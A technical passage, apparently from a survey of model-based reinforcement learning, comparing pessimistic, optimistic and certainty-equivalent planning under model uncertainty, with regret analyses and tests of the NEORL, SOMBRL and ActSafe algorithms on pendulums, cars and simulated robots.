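If the data are fixed, pessimism is the natural choice because its guarantee requires good data only about a good policy, not about every policy. The derivation also works with any other policy in place of π*, so the chosen policy is worse than Steady by at most twice Steady's error bound, or 0.04. Yu and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for discounted reward. Pessimistic planning also gives a lower limit on the reward the chosen policy will earn, here 0.68, before the policy is run.

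The optimistic bound can also be computed in advance, since π̂ is known. This helps little when the data are fixed, because the optimistic rule favours policies with a large Σ and no new data will reduce it.

The order changes if the controller can keep learning. Suppose running Bold reveals its true value but gives no information about the other two. The trusting planner then switches to Steady and stays there, losing 0.21 per step. The pessimistic planner never leaves Steady. The optimistic planner tries Untried next, because its upper bound of 0.95 is now the highest, and finds the best policy.

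Running a policy corrects errors that made it look too good, but an error that makes a policy look too bad can last forever because the planner never runs that policy. Optimistic planning avoids this problem. Whenever its loss is large, model uncertainty must be high along the chosen path, so running the policy produces informative data.

Sukhija and colleagues compared the two rules on a real radio-controlled car that had to drift into a parking space. The reward was sparse, so the car received almost nothing until it was close to the goal. Without an uncertainty bonus, the learner succeeded in one of five attempts and in the others settled on not moving from the start. With the bonus, it learned the manoeuvre. The two rules did about equally well in simulation with a dense reward, which guides the car all the way. The researchers also penalized large actions in two simulated tasks, where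 the learner without a bonus failed because doing nothing had a known, mildly good reward and the model had no data on anything better.

### When trusting the model is enough

Planning as if the fitted model were exact is called certainty equivalence. It loses very little in linear-quadratic control, an important class of problems where the next state is a linear function of the current state and input, plus noise, and the cost is quadratic in the state and input.

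Take one state variable, with x₊ = ax + bu + w, cost qx² + ru² and noise of standard deviation 1. The best controller is u = −kx with

k = abP/(r + b²P), where P = q + a²rP/(r + b²P)

P is also the lowest average cost. If a = b = q = r = 1, the equation for P becomes P² = P + 1, so P = 1.618 and k = 0.618. Suppose the designer knows b, q and r but has a slightly wrong value for a.

| Quantity | Believed a = 1.1 | Believed a = 1.05 |
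|---|---|---|
| Chosen k | 0.703 | 0.660 |
| Predicted average cost | 1.774 | 1.693 |
| True average cost | 1.639 | 1.623 |
| Prediction error, chosen controller | 0.135 | 0.070 |
| Prediction error, best controller | 0.182 | 0.081 |
| Loss | 0.021 | 0.005 |

Halving the error in *a* roughly halves the prediction errors but divides the loss by four. The chosen *k* moves away from 0.618 in proportion to the error in *a*. Because the true cost is flat at its minimum, the loss near the minimum is about three times the square of the error in *k*.

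The general bound for trusting the model adds the two prediction errors. For a = 1.1 that gives 0.317, which is 15 times the actual loss. The bound is loose because the model overestimates the cost of both controllers by similar amounts, and these errors largely cancel when the two are compared.

Mania, Tu and Recht proved in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) that the loss from trusting the model is of order ε² for any number of state variables, where ε is the error in the model's matrices. They compare this with the order-ε guarantee for an earlier controller that Dean and colleagues designed to withstand model error. Since ε typically shrinks as 1/√N with N records, the guaranteed loss falls as 1/N for the trusting controller and as 1/√N for the robust one.

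This guarantee applies only when ε is small, and the trusting controller needs a much smaller ε than the robust one. Suppose a is really 2.7 but the designer believes it is 2, with b, q and r equal to 1. The designer then chooses k = 1.618, so the real state follows x₊ = 1.08x + w and grows without limit. The model predicts an average cost of 4.24, but the true cost is infinite. Mania and colleagues conclude that robustness matters when uncertainty is moderate.

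*Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) extended the second-order result to every linear system that some linear controller can stabilise. If the estimated matrices are close enough to the true ones, the loss is at most 142 · ‖P‖⁸ times the sum of the squared errors in their entries. In the scalar example, this constant is about 6,700, whereas the actual ratio of loss to squared error is about 2.1. The bound shows how quickly the loss shrinks as the estimates improve, but it is much too loose for estimating the loss.

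Even here, a controller that keeps learning cannot rely on the model alone. If it always applies u = −0.618x, its data determine only a − 0.618b, the coefficient of the combined system. The pair a = 1.1, b = 1.162 fits those data as well as a = b = 1, but its best k is 0.649. To tell the two pairs apart, the controller must sometimes depart from this rule. Simchowitz and Foster show that adding random noise to the input is enough. Regret then grows as the square root of the running time, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate.

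### What changes in nonlinear systems

The second-order argument holds when the chosen policy stays close to a smooth optimum. In a nonlinear system, however, a small model error can make the planner choose a completely different policy, such as leaving a pendulum hanging instead of swinging it up. If the model underestimates the best policy's average reward by e and overestimates another's by e, the loss can be almost 2e, which is proportional to the error, as the general bound allows.

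In a linear system, varied data from any region determine a and b, which fix the dynamics everywhere, but a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel learns mainly about states near its data. A controller that trusts its model can therefore have an excellent model of its own path and a poor one of the path the best policy would take. Adding random noise to the inputs may not move the system onto that better path. Simchowitz and Foster note that in general problems with finitely many states, this kind of exploration can take time exponential in the horizon.

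### A penalty or the worst model

Another way to be cautious is to evaluate each policy on the worst model in the plausible set M_n and pick the policy that maximises

min over f in M_n of J(π, f)

If λ is large enough to cover every plausible model, this minimum is never below the penalised value J(π, μ) − λΣ(π, μ), so planning against the worst model is the less pessimistic of the two. Its loss is also at most 2λΣ(π*, μ), because the value of π* under any plausible model is within λΣ(π*, μ) of its predicted value.

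A uniform penalty also applies to uncertainty that doesn't affect the average reward. Suppose the model's predictions are uncertain about how fast a fallen rod swings, but the reward is zero at any speed and bringing the rod upright always takes equally long. All plausible models then give the same average reward, so this uncertainty has no effect on worst-case planning, though it still increases the penalty.

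The penalty is easy to compute. The planner simulates only the mean model and subtracts λ‖σ_n‖ from the reward at each step, so any ordinary planning method works, whereas finding the worst model requires a search over functions for every policy considered. The total penalty also grows with the time spent in uncertain states, so a policy can cross a small unknown region if the gain is large enough. Yu and colleagues suggest that this may be an advantage over methods that end a simulated run as soon as uncertainty passes a threshold.

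### Robust average-reward problems

Worst-case planning has its own theory for problems with finitely many states. A robust average-reward problem has a nominal model, the best estimate of the transition probabilities, and a set of alternative models around it. An imaginary opponent, usually called nature, picks the alternative that gives the controller the lowest average reward.

Most of this theory assumes rectangularity: nature chooses separately for each state and action. The planner can then handle the worst case one step at a time, with a modified Bellman equation:

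J + B(s) = max over actions a of { r(s, a) + min over allowed p of the mean of B(s′) under p }

Here s′ is the next state and p is its probability distribution. Wang and Atia note that without rectangularity, there may be no optimal policy, or the optimal policy may depend on the whole history.

Rectangularity makes the worst case too pessimistic when one physical cause produces all the errors. If the rod's mass is uncertain, the worst case may combine a heavy rod at one angle with a light rod at another, even though the rod has only one mass. The plausible set of a Gaussian process is nearly rectangular too, since it contains any continuous function that stays inside the band.

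For rectangular sets, a simple test shows whether the nominal model is good enough. Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, let the true model differ from the nominal one by moving up to a fraction κ of the probability from some next states to others. They assume that every policy, under every allowed model, leads to a single recurrent class, a group of states that the machine never leaves and keeps revisiting. Let H be the span of the nominal model's optimal bias function, or 1 if the span is smaller. Some policy that is optimal for the nominal model has a worst-case average reward within κH of the best possible.

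The product κH has the same form as the earlier error bound, a one-step error times the size of the bias. In the crude pendulum, H is 16.7. If the worst-case model can move a probability of κ = 0.005, it raises the chance of a fall from 1 to 1.5 percent and lowers the chance of recovery from 5 to 4.5 percent. The average reward then drops from 0.83 to 0.75, a loss of exactly κH. The test needs only the nominal bias function because κ limits the error at every state, whichever path the real machine takes. For a Gaussian process, any such uniform limit is far above the typical error, so the bound has to account for the errors along the machine's actual path.

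If κH is below the accuracy the designer wants, planning with the nominal model is enough. Otherwise, learning a robust policy can take many more samples. Yang and colleagues show that the number needed per state and action is proportional to the sum of two terms: the smaller of the nominal and robust spans, and κ times the square of the robust span. With both spans equal to 100 and κ = 0.05, the second term makes the number six times as large, ignoring constants and logarithms. They assume the learner can sample any state and action at will from a simulator of the nominal model, which makes learning easier.

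### Several recurrent classes

If a machine can enter different groups of states that it can never leave, its average reward depends on which group it ends up in. The Hopper that cannot get up after a fall is an example. The conditions for the Gaussian-process bound exclude such machines, but Wang and Atia (September 2026) cover them for finite problems.

In their Bellman system, g(s) is the worst-case long-run average reward from state s. For each action, nature minimises the expected g of the next state, and the controller picks an action that maximises this minimum. Both use immediate reward and bias only to break ties in expected g, because no temporary reward can make up for a permanently lower average. Any finite solution gives the best worst-case average from every starting state and a fixed policy that achieves it.

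A finite solution always exists if the set of allowed probabilities is a polytope, which has flat faces and finitely many corners, but may not exist if the set has a curved boundary. In one three-state example, the worst-case average is 0, but the worst-case total reward had fallen to −339 after 65,536 steps and was still falling. When Wang and Atia made the set slightly smaller, the total settled at about −3. An optimal policy exists in both cases, but the bias function is finite only for the smaller set.

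They also compared their planner with one that trusts the nominal model, on three small problems. Each problem has a risky action, whose outcome depends on an uncertain probability, and a more reliable alternative.

| Problem | Risky action, nominal | Risky action, worst case | Robust choice, worst case | Worst-case loss of nominal planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary leakage | 1.5 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
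| Periodic states | 0 | −1 | −0.075 | 0.925 |
| Safe or risky | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

In the last problem, the safe action leads to a permanent reward of 1 with probability 0.4, and otherwise to a permanent reward of 0. The risky action has the same two outcomes, but its probability of reaching the reward of 1 could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. The nominal model uses 0.5, so the nominal planner chooses the risky action. In the worst case, its average reward is 0.1, compared with 0.4 for the safe action.

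Wang and Atia designed these problems so that the best action under the nominal model would be the wrong one, and they used very wide uncertainty ranges. The nominal planner's losses therefore show what can happen, not what is typical. If the nominal model is correct, the robust planner loses 0.5, 0.075 and 0.1 on the three problems. These losses are smaller than the nominal planner's, but both are permanent because the first choice leads to states from which the controller cannot return.

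## Exploring by optimism without resets

An optimistic planner can lose much reward only when it follows a path the model is uncertain about, and following that path produces data that correct the model. A regret guarantee for a single run without resets also requires a rule for when to change the policy. Each new policy starts from the state where the previous one ended, and frequent changes can destabilise a machine that any one of the policies would keep stable. NEORL (Nonepisodic Optimistic RL) has such a rule, and Sukhija and colleagues believe that its regret bound was the first of its kind for general nonlinear dynamics without resets.

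### Choosing a policy and a model together

After n updates, NEORL searches over policies and plausible models at the same time:

(π_n, f_n) = the pair that maximises J(π, f), with f in both M_n and M_0

If the confidence band contains f*, the pair (π*, f*) is among the candidates, so J(π_n, f_n) is at least J(π*, f*). The controller runs π_n on the real machine, adds the new records to its data and searches again without resetting the machine.

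When there is little data on a pendulum, the search may find a model in which one weak push swings the rod upright. The controller tries the push, the rod falls back, and the new data rule out that model, so the next search has to find another way up. Eventually the remaining models agree closely with f* along the chosen path. The policy's average reward is then close to its model's prediction, and that prediction is at least the best achievable average.

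Searching over functions is difficult, so the tested version of NEORL uses a technique that Curi and colleagues introduced for episodic learning in 2020. Every model in the band has the form μ_n(z) + β_nσ_n(z)η(z), where each component of η lies between −1 and 1. The planner treats η as extra inputs, as if it could choose the model's errors along with the motor's torque. This turns the search into an ordinary planning problem with more inputs. The number rises from 1 to 4 for Gymnasium's pendulum and from 12 to 70 for the simulated soft arm. The planner can also choose different values of η on two visits to the same state, so its plan may be more optimistic than any single model would allow.

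### When to update the model

During a run, the controller adds up log(1 + σ_n²/σ²) over all steps and all state components, with σ_n taken from the last update, and ends the run when the total exceeds log 2. Sukhija and colleagues describe this threshold as one bit of information, but it is half a bit under the usual definition, which includes a factor of ½.

With a single state component and noise of 0.1, one step in unexplored territory, where σ_n is about 0.8, adds 4.2 and ends the run. Where σ_n is 0.01, each step adds about 0.01 and the run lasts 70 steps. If the controller has N records' worth of data at every point of its path, each step adds about 1/N, so the next update comes after roughly 0.7N steps. The data then grow by about 70 percent between updates, and 18 updates are enough to go from 100 records' worth to a million.

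In general, every run collects a fixed minimum of information, so the number of updates in T steps is at most a constant multiple of the information gain Γ_T. The published multiple, 1.9, omits a factor of 2 from the definition of Γ_T and does not account for the number of state components. For three components, the argument gives 9.6. This changes the constant in the regret bound but not the rate.

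### The minimum run length

Switching between policies can make the state grow without bound, even when each policy alone would bring it to zero. Suppose the state is (x, y) and there is no noise. One policy moves the state to (2y, 0) and the other moves it to (0, 2x). Either policy alone brings every state to (0, 0) within two steps. But if the controller alternates between them at every step, the state can go from (1, 0) to (0, 2), then to (4, 0) and (0, 8), doubling in size each time. Keeping each policy for at least two steps prevents this growth.

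*NEORL* allows each policy its own energy function. All of these functions must lie between C_l · ξ(‖x‖) and C_u · ξ(‖x‖), where ξ is an increasing function of distance from the origin. When the policy changes, the energy of the current state can therefore jump by a factor of up to C_u/C_l. Each step then multiplies the energy by the drift factor a on average, apart from the constant b. A run of H steps makes up for the jump if

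(C_u/C_l) · a^H < 1, which means H > log(C_u/C_l) / log(1/a)

With a ratio of 10 and a drift factor of 0.9, the right-hand side is 21.9, so the controller must keep each policy for at least 22 steps.

At exactly 22 steps, 10 · 0.9^22 is 0.985, barely below 1, so the proof limits the long-run expected energy only to about 6,600b, compared with 10b under a single fixed policy. Raising the minimum to 44 steps lowers the limit to about 120b, so a designer has good reason to require more than 22.

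If the same energy function works for every policy, the energy does not jump and no minimum is needed. Two cases described earlier meet this condition: a machine with bounded inputs and one stabilising policy, and a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel that models the next state itself.

### The regret proof

Let B_n be the bias function of π_n on the optimistic model f_n. The proof first replaces the best achievable average J(π*, f*) with J(π_n, f_n), which is at least as large. The expected loss at step t is then at most the expected value of J(π_n, f_n) − r(x_t, u_t). By the Bellman equation on f_n, this difference equals the expected bias of the model's next state minus B_n(x_t). Adding and subtracting the expected bias of the real next state gives

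J(π_n, f_n) − r(x_t, u_t) = { E[B_n(f_n(x_t) + w)] − E[B_n(f*(x_t) + w)] } + { E[B_n(x_{t+1})] − B_n(x_t) }

The first bracket is the effect of model error, in the same form as in the bound on average-reward error. The shift inequality and the confidence band limit it to 2β_n‖σ_n‖/σ times q, the spread of the bias over the likely next states. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to all T steps gives

total model error ≤ (2β_T/σ) · √(sum of E[q²]) · √(sum of E[‖σ_n‖²])

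The first square root grows as √T because the expected squared energy stays bounded. The second grows only as √Γ_T. A visit to an uncertain state provides a lot of information, and the total information cannot exceed Γ_T, so such visits must become rare. The multiplier β_T contributes another √Γ_T, so the product grows as Γ_T√T.

In the second bracket, all the intermediate terms of a run cancel. What remains is the bias of the run's last state minus that of its first. If each of these differences is bounded on average, this switching term is at most proportional to the number of updates, and therefore to Γ_T. The model error dominates, and

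R_T ≤ constant · Γ_T · √T

The published analysis of the switching term has a gap because it treats run lengths as fixed in advance. The update rule ends a run when the controller reaches uncertain states, which may have high energy. A bound on expected energy at a fixed time does not apply to times chosen this way. The rate still holds if all policies share an energy function. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the sum of the energies at the update times is at most the square root of the number of updates times the square root of the sum of squared energies over all T steps. The switching term is then of order √(Γ_T · T), which is smaller than Γ_T√T.

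The constant is a bigger practical problem. Because the model stays fixed during a run, the proof has to compare the model's outdated σ_n with the uncertainty that would remain if the controller updated the model at every step. The published lemma bounds the ratio between them by a determinant, which multiplies the contributions of all the steps. With four state variables, noise of 0.1, a kernel variance of 1 and a minimum run of 22 steps, the factor C′ is about 10^88. The argument needs only the largest eigenvalue of the same matrix, which is at most 1 plus the sum of the contributions. Using this bound instead reduces C′ to about 44.

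The guarantee also relies on the machine being able to recover from every policy the planner may choose. An optimistic controller tries any policy that could work according to its model, and a single bad attempt could leave the Hopper robot on the ground for the rest of the run.

### A bonus for uncertainty

SOMBRL, short for Scalable and Optimistic Model-Based RL, avoids the search over models. It takes one plausible model f_n and picks the policy that maximises

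J(π, f_n) + λ_n · Σ_n(π, f_n)

This is the optimistic rule described earlier, with f_n in place of the mean model. The theorem requires f_n to lie in both M_n and M_0. The tested version plans with the mean model, which might not lie in both. SOMBRL keeps NEORL's rule for when to update.

Sukhija and colleagues split the regret of SOMBRL into two parts. One is the difference between the average reward predicted on f_n and the reward earned. NEORL's argument applies to it unchanged and gives Γ_T√T. The other part is the bonus, which is λ_n times the path uncertainty on the model, summed over the run. Information gain limits the uncertainty along the real path, but the bonus uses the uncertainty along the model's path. To relate the two, the proof treats ‖σ_n‖ as a reward and applies the NEORL analysis again. The summed path uncertainty is then of order Γ_T√T. Multiplying by λ_n, which grows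 as √Γ_T, gives

R_T ≤ constant · Γ_T^1.5 · √T

The simpler algorithm's guarantee is therefore weaker by a factor of √Γ_T. It also depends on the plain-average form of the error bound, which requires a single limit on q that holds at every state, whereas NEORL requires only that the average of q² be bounded.

### How smooth the dynamics must be

A regret bound is informative only if it grows more slowly than T. For a Matérn kernel, Γ_T grows as T^(d/(2ν+d)) up to logarithmic factors, where d is the total number of state and input variables. NEORL's bound is sublinear if this exponent is below 1/2, which means ν > d/2, and SOMBRL's if it is below 1/3, which means ν > d.

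| Machine | d | NEORL needs ν above | SOMBRL needs ν above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gymnasium pendulum | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Simulated swimmer | 33 | 16.5 | 33 |
| Simulated soft arm | 70 | 35 | 70 |

Functions in the space of a Matérn kernel have roughly ν + d/2 derivatives. The pendulum's dynamics would therefore need more than four derivatives for NEORL's bound to be sublinear, and more than six for SOMBRL's. With the common choice ν = 5/2, only NEORL's bound is sublinear. Its bound on the loss per step shrinks as T^(−1/18), so halving it takes about 260,000 times as many steps.

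With an RBF kernel, both bounds are sublinear in any dimension, but for d = 4 they become useful only after a very long time. Even if every constant is 1, (log T)^5 · √T falls below T only after about 3 · 10^15 steps. At the pendulum's 20 steps per second, that is more than five million years, whereas the tested controller learned in about 50 seconds. For SOMBRL, the threshold is about 8 · 10^26 steps.

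Sukhija and colleagues leave lower bounds on NEORL's regret to future work, but a special case of the control problem already gives one. Suppose the next state is g(u) + w, whatever the current state, and the reward is the state itself. The controller then only has to find the input with the highest g, which is a bandit problem. Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher proved in 2017 that, with a Matérn kernel, the worst-case regret of any bandit algorithm grows at least as fast as T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)), which equals √(Γ_T · T) up to logarithmic factors. For a one-dimensional input and ν = 5/2, the exponent of T is 0.58 in this lower bound, 0.67 in NEORL's upper bound and 0.75 in SOMBRL's.

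### Predicting values and sampling models

*Kernel-Based Function Approximation for Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Vakili and Olkhovskaya, 2024) also uses optimism to maximise average reward over an unlimited run. It uses kernel regression to predict the expected future reward from the next state, instead of predicting the next state itself. The confidence band therefore applies directly to future reward, with no separate step to convert errors in the dynamics into errors in reward. In exchange, the method assumes that the probability of each possible next state, as a function of the current state and input, belongs to the kernel's space. *NEORL* makes this kind of assumption only about the expected next state, but it also requires Gaussian noise.

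Thompson sampling explores by drawing one model at random from the posterior, planning as if that model were correct, and running the resulting policy. Bayrooti, Prorok and colleagues (2025) analyse this method for episodes of fixed length in *No-Regret Thompson Sampling for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. Their regret bound is of order √(Γ_T · T) up to logarithmic factors, where T is the total number of steps across all episodes. This bound is smaller than NEORL's by a factor of √Γ_T and is sublinear for all the Matérn kernels they consider.

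Their assumptions are quite different from NEORL's. The reward and dynamics are unknown, but both are random draws from a Gaussian process whose kernel the designer knows. The confidence multiplier then grows only as the square root of a logarithm, which accounts for the better rate. The current state and input also determine the next state exactly, without process noise. The value functions have bounded first and second derivatives, but these bounds can grow exponentially with the horizon if the machine amplifies small differences in state, as in the comparison of trajectories described earlier.

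Bayrooti and colleagues tested the method on 200 random environments, each for 1,000 episodes of 20 steps. When they drew the environments from the same kernel that the learner used, regret was lowest for the RBF kernel, higher for Matérn with ν = 5/2 and highest with ν = 3/2, as expected from the kernels' information gain. In two navigation tasks, where the reward was positive only near the goal, regret grew faster with the RBF kernel than with the Matérn kernels. A smooth kernel has the best guarantee, but learning with it can be slower when the real problem is rough. All these tests were episodic, and Bayrooti and colleagues leave infinite horizons to future work.

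Iten, Treven and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL*, extend SOMBRL's bonus to systems described by differential equations, where the controller must also decide when to measure. They argue that a fixed number of measurements per episode is too few, because the bound involves uncertainty along the whole continuous path. Taking n equally spaced measurements in episode n is enough, for a total of 5,050 over 100 episodes. Like the two 2026 works described earlier, on time-varying dynamics and on posterior sampling, this method needs episodes.

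### NEORL's tests

Sukhija and colleagues tested NEORL without resets during learning on seven simulated tasks: a pendulum, a car in a valley, a cart with a pole, a two-joint arm that reaches for a target, a swimmer, a racing car and a soft robotic arm. They modelled the dynamics with ensembles of neural networks, using the networks' disagreement as model uncertainty, and repeated the pendulum task with a Gaussian process. They ran each test with ten random seeds.

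The three competing controllers had the same kind of model and planner as NEORL but handled uncertainty differently. One planned with the mean model, one averaged its predictions over the plausible models, and one used Thompson sampling. NEORL reached the best average reward on every task, within about 1,000 steps. The mean-model controller did worst overall. It failed on the pendulum with both types of model and on the car in the valley, and it was unstable on the arm and the cart.

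The benefit of optimism is clearest in *MountainCar*, a standard task in which a car must drive out of a valley. The engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so the car has to rock back and forth first. Each step carries a penalty of 100 until the car reaches the goal, plus a small penalty for using the engine. If a controller has never reached the goal, its model predicts that driving only adds to the penalty, so its best plan is to stay still. NEORL considers every plausible model, including those in which the car reaches the top, and it was the only one of the four controllers to solve the task.

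In a separate test, the controllers had to balance a pole on a cart, and the simulator reset the cart whenever the pole fell. This setup fits NEORL's theory if triggering a reset counts as part of the policy, since the resets keep the state within a bounded region. All four controllers learned the task, and NEORL did so with the fewest resets and the lowest regret.

### SOMBRL's tests

The tests of SOMBRL cover more kinds of task, but only some of them were nonepisodic.

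| Test | Model | Resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum and car in the valley, first version | Gaussian process | None |
| The same tasks, second version | Gaussian process | After every episode |
| Larger simulated robots | Neural networks | After every episode |
| Control from images, including Atari games | Neural networks | After every episode |
| Radio-controlled car | Neural networks | After every episode |

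In the Gaussian-process tests, each with five seeds, SOMBRL did better than the optimistic methods that search over models. These were NEORL in the tests without resets and HUCRL, Curi and colleagues' episodic method, in the tests with resets. NEORL and HUCRL both did better than the mean-model controller and the one that averages over models. The regret bounds would suggest that NEORL does better than SOMBRL. Sukhija and colleagues think it did worse because the joint search over policies and models is hard to do well, so the planner often misses the best optimistic plan.

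The search is also slower. Training on the pendulum took 90 minutes with HUCRL and 30 minutes with SOMBRL. On the car in the valley, it took 31.5 and 13.8 minutes. The comparison includes HUCRL, which is episodic, but not NEORL, which uses the same extra inputs.

The radio-controlled car learned its parking manoeuvre in 20 episodes. Simulations of the same task with different rewards help to explain why the learner without a bonus succeeded only once in five attempts. The car received a substantial reward only within a certain distance of the goal, called the margin. The real car used a margin of 5, whereas earlier work had used 20. In the simulations, the learners with and without a bonus did about equally well at a margin of 20, but as the margin shrank, the one without a bonus did worse than the other.

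A reward bonus still works in larger tests, where a search over models would be impractical. One simulated humanoid has 67 state variables and 21 inputs, so a search over models would need 88 inputs. SOMBRL learned the humanoid's tasks faster than the versions without a bonus. In the Atari game *Venture*, where rewards are rare, Dreamer, a widely used method that learns from images, scored only with the bonus. The bonus added little training time. Training Dreamer for 100,000 steps took 46 minutes with it and 42 without.

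### How the tested controllers depart from the theory

The tested version of NEORL updates every 10 steps on most tasks, every 20 on the soft arm and every 200 on the swimmer. Over 1,000 steps, an interval of 10 means 100 updates, and the proof bounds the loss of reward from each one by the span of the bias. For the crude pendulum, these bounds add up to 1,670, more than the 1,000 units of reward available in that time. The actual loss is probably much smaller. Since the last state of one run is the first state of the next, the loss from a switch is the difference between two successive bias functions at the same state. This difference is small once the model has settled, but the published proof does not use that fact.

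Both methods also plan over a short horizon instead of maximising average reward. In these tests NEORL looked ahead 20 steps on the pendulum and 50 on the car in the valley. In the crude pendulum, starting upright yields 16.7 more reward in the long run than starting with the rod hanging, but only 11.8 of this falls within the first 20 steps. A 20-step planner would therefore leave the rod hanging if swinging it up incurred a penalty of 14, even though swinging it up would yield more reward in the long run. A 50-step planner would swing it up, because 15.9 of the difference falls within its horizon. The short horizon is less of a problem when rewards guide the controller all the way to the goal.

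The confidence bands are heuristic too. NEORL fixed the multiplier at 2 (1 on the swimmer and the soft arm) and searched all models in M_n, including any outside M_0. SOMBRL refitted the kernel during learning in its Gaussian-process tests. For neural ensembles, no theorem guarantees that the true dynamics lie within a given multiple of the networks' disagreement, so the regret bound does not apply on most tasks.

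SOMBRL's λ is furthest from its theoretical value. In the crude pendulum with noise of 0.1, the error bound gave λ = 189, which makes the bonus exceed the largest possible reward wherever ‖σ_n‖ is above 0.0053. The task reward would have little effect on the controller until it had about 360 records' worth of data at every point of its path. Sukhija and colleagues used λ = 10 in the Gaussian-process tests. On the radio-controlled car, they lowered it from 0.5 to 0 over the first ten episodes, leaving only the task reward.

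For the larger simulated tasks they adjusted λ automatically. The rule raises λ when the model is less uncertain about the current policy's inputs than about those of a slowly updated copy of the policy. On *Reacher Hard* and *Finger Turn Hard*, two simulated control tasks, plain Dreamer needed fewer steps to learn than the version with the bonus, probably because the automatic λ was larger than exploration required.

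## Certifying a policy's expected cost before it runs

NEORL and SOMBRL will try any policy that might earn a high reward, even one that might damage the machine. The bound on average-reward error also applies to a safety cost, so it can rule out such policies before they run. Sukhija and colleagues mention safe reinforcement learning as a possible use of such bounds.

### The average-cost certificate

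Let c(x, u) be a known safety cost between 0 and 1. It could be 1 at every step in which a robot touches an obstacle, and 0 otherwise. Let J_c(π, f) be the long-run average of this cost, and let d be the highest average that the designer accepts. For the mean model μ_n, the error bound gives

J_c(π, f*) ≤ J_c(π, μ_n) + λ_n · Σ_n(π, μ_n)

The designer can compute the right-hand side by simulating π on the model. If it is at most d, the true average cost is also at most d, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here λ_n must be large enough for the bias function of the cost, which may be much larger or smaller than the reward's. As in SOMBRL's theorem, the model must lie in both M_n and M_0, so the designer may have to use a model other than the mean.

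The probability applies to all policies and updates at once, so testing a million policies does not raise the chance of a wrong certificate. But if the confidence band does not contain f*, many certificates may be wrong together.

A worst-case certificate uses the highest average cost under any plausible model. It is less cautious than the penalty but requires a search over functions, as planning does. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this search in episodic tasks by drawing a finite number of models from the Gaussian process and enforcing the constraint on each. With enough draws, at least one model is close to f* everywhere with high probability. The proof requires far more draws than were needed in practice to get safe policies.

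### How the certified set grows

Suppose the crude pendulum counts as unsafe while its rod is down, and the designer accepts this up to a quarter of the time, so d = 0.25. The cost is 1 minus the reward, so its bias varies as much as before and the earlier value λ = 189 still applies. If the noise is 0.1 and the data at every point of a policy's path is equivalent to N records, the penalty is 18.9/√N.

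| Records' worth at every point | Penalty | Highest predicted cost that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.60 | None |
| 10,000 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 100,000 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

A policy that keeps the rod up five-sixths of the time has an average cost of 0.17 and passes certification after about 51,000 records' worth of data. With less than about 5,700 records' worth, even a policy with a predicted cost of zero fails, so the certified set is empty. The published constants are much larger than 189, so with them the set would stay empty until far more data had been collected.

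Since λ_n grows with the confidence multiplier, the penalty can rise on a path that the controller no longer visits. Earlier certificates remain valid because they concern the average cost on f*, which stays the same unless the machine changes. The designer can therefore keep every policy that has passed.

If the set is empty, the controller cannot run any policy, so it collects no data and the set stays empty. It therefore needs a starting policy whose safety the designer knows from another source, such as a simulator or years of use. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows that in episodic problems, a learner that knows a strictly safe policy can, with high probability, avoid violating the constraint, while its regret over K episodes grows roughly as √K. If the learner knows only that such a policy exists,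 the paper's method keeps the total violation bounded but not at zero.

The starting policy also limits what the controller can learn. A policy that leaves the pendulum hanging provides almost no data about the upright position, so a swing-up policy stays uncertified. The set of certified policies grows as the controller runs policies that stay mostly in states the model has data on and go slightly beyond them.

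### Choosing among certified policies

Safe exploration uses pessimism to decide which policies the controller may run, and optimism or a search for information to choose among them. Optimism about reward may not be enough, as in a hypothetical example where a car on a track has an average cost limit of 0.10.

| Policy | Worst-case cost | Best-case reward |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Swerve | 0.09 | 0.45 |
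| Fast | 0.17 | 0.95 |

Fast fails the safety test. Of the other two, Slow has the higher best-case reward, so an optimistic planner runs Slow and may never switch. But running Swerve would measure how well the tyres grip in sharp turns. Suppose those data lower Fast's worst-case cost to 0.08. The controller could then run Fast, the best policy, but only because it first ran Swerve despite its lower best-case reward. An exploration method for safe learning therefore has to give weight to data that could certify new policies.

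### ActSafe

*ActSafe* (Yarden As, Bhavya Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) handles this in two phases, starting from a set of policies that the designer knows to be safe. In the first phase, the controller ignores the task reward and runs the allowed policy with the highest total model uncertainty along its path. In the second, it maximises reward among the allowed policies. The limit d applies to the expected total cost of a T-step episode.

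The pessimistic cost P_n(π) is the highest expected cost of π on any dynamics that all the confidence bands so far allow. A new policy π joins the safe set if some policy π′ already in the set satisfies

P_n(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

The distance D bounds how much the expected cost can rise when π replaces π′. If the two policies' inputs differ by Δu at some step, that step adds at most

L_c · ‖Δu‖ + T · C_max · L_f · ‖Δu‖/σ

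where L_c and L_f are Lipschitz constants of the cost and the dynamics, and C_max is the highest cost per step. The first term covers the immediate cost. The second covers all later cost, using the shift inequality with T · C_max in place of the spread q.

This rule is safe but extremely slow. Suppose T = 1,000, the noise is 0.1, the other constants equal 1, and a safe policy's pessimistic cost is 10 below the limit. A new policy can then join only if its inputs differ from that policy's by at most about one millionth on average. D also depends on the real machine's path, which the designer does not know.

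The practical version of ActSafe tests each policy directly and allows it if its expected cost is at most d under every model in the current band. This is the worst-case certificate for a fixed horizon. A policy can pass this test without being close to any earlier policy, so the resulting set is not in general a subset of the original safe set, although *ActSafe* describes it as one. The direct test is still safe whenever the band contains f*.

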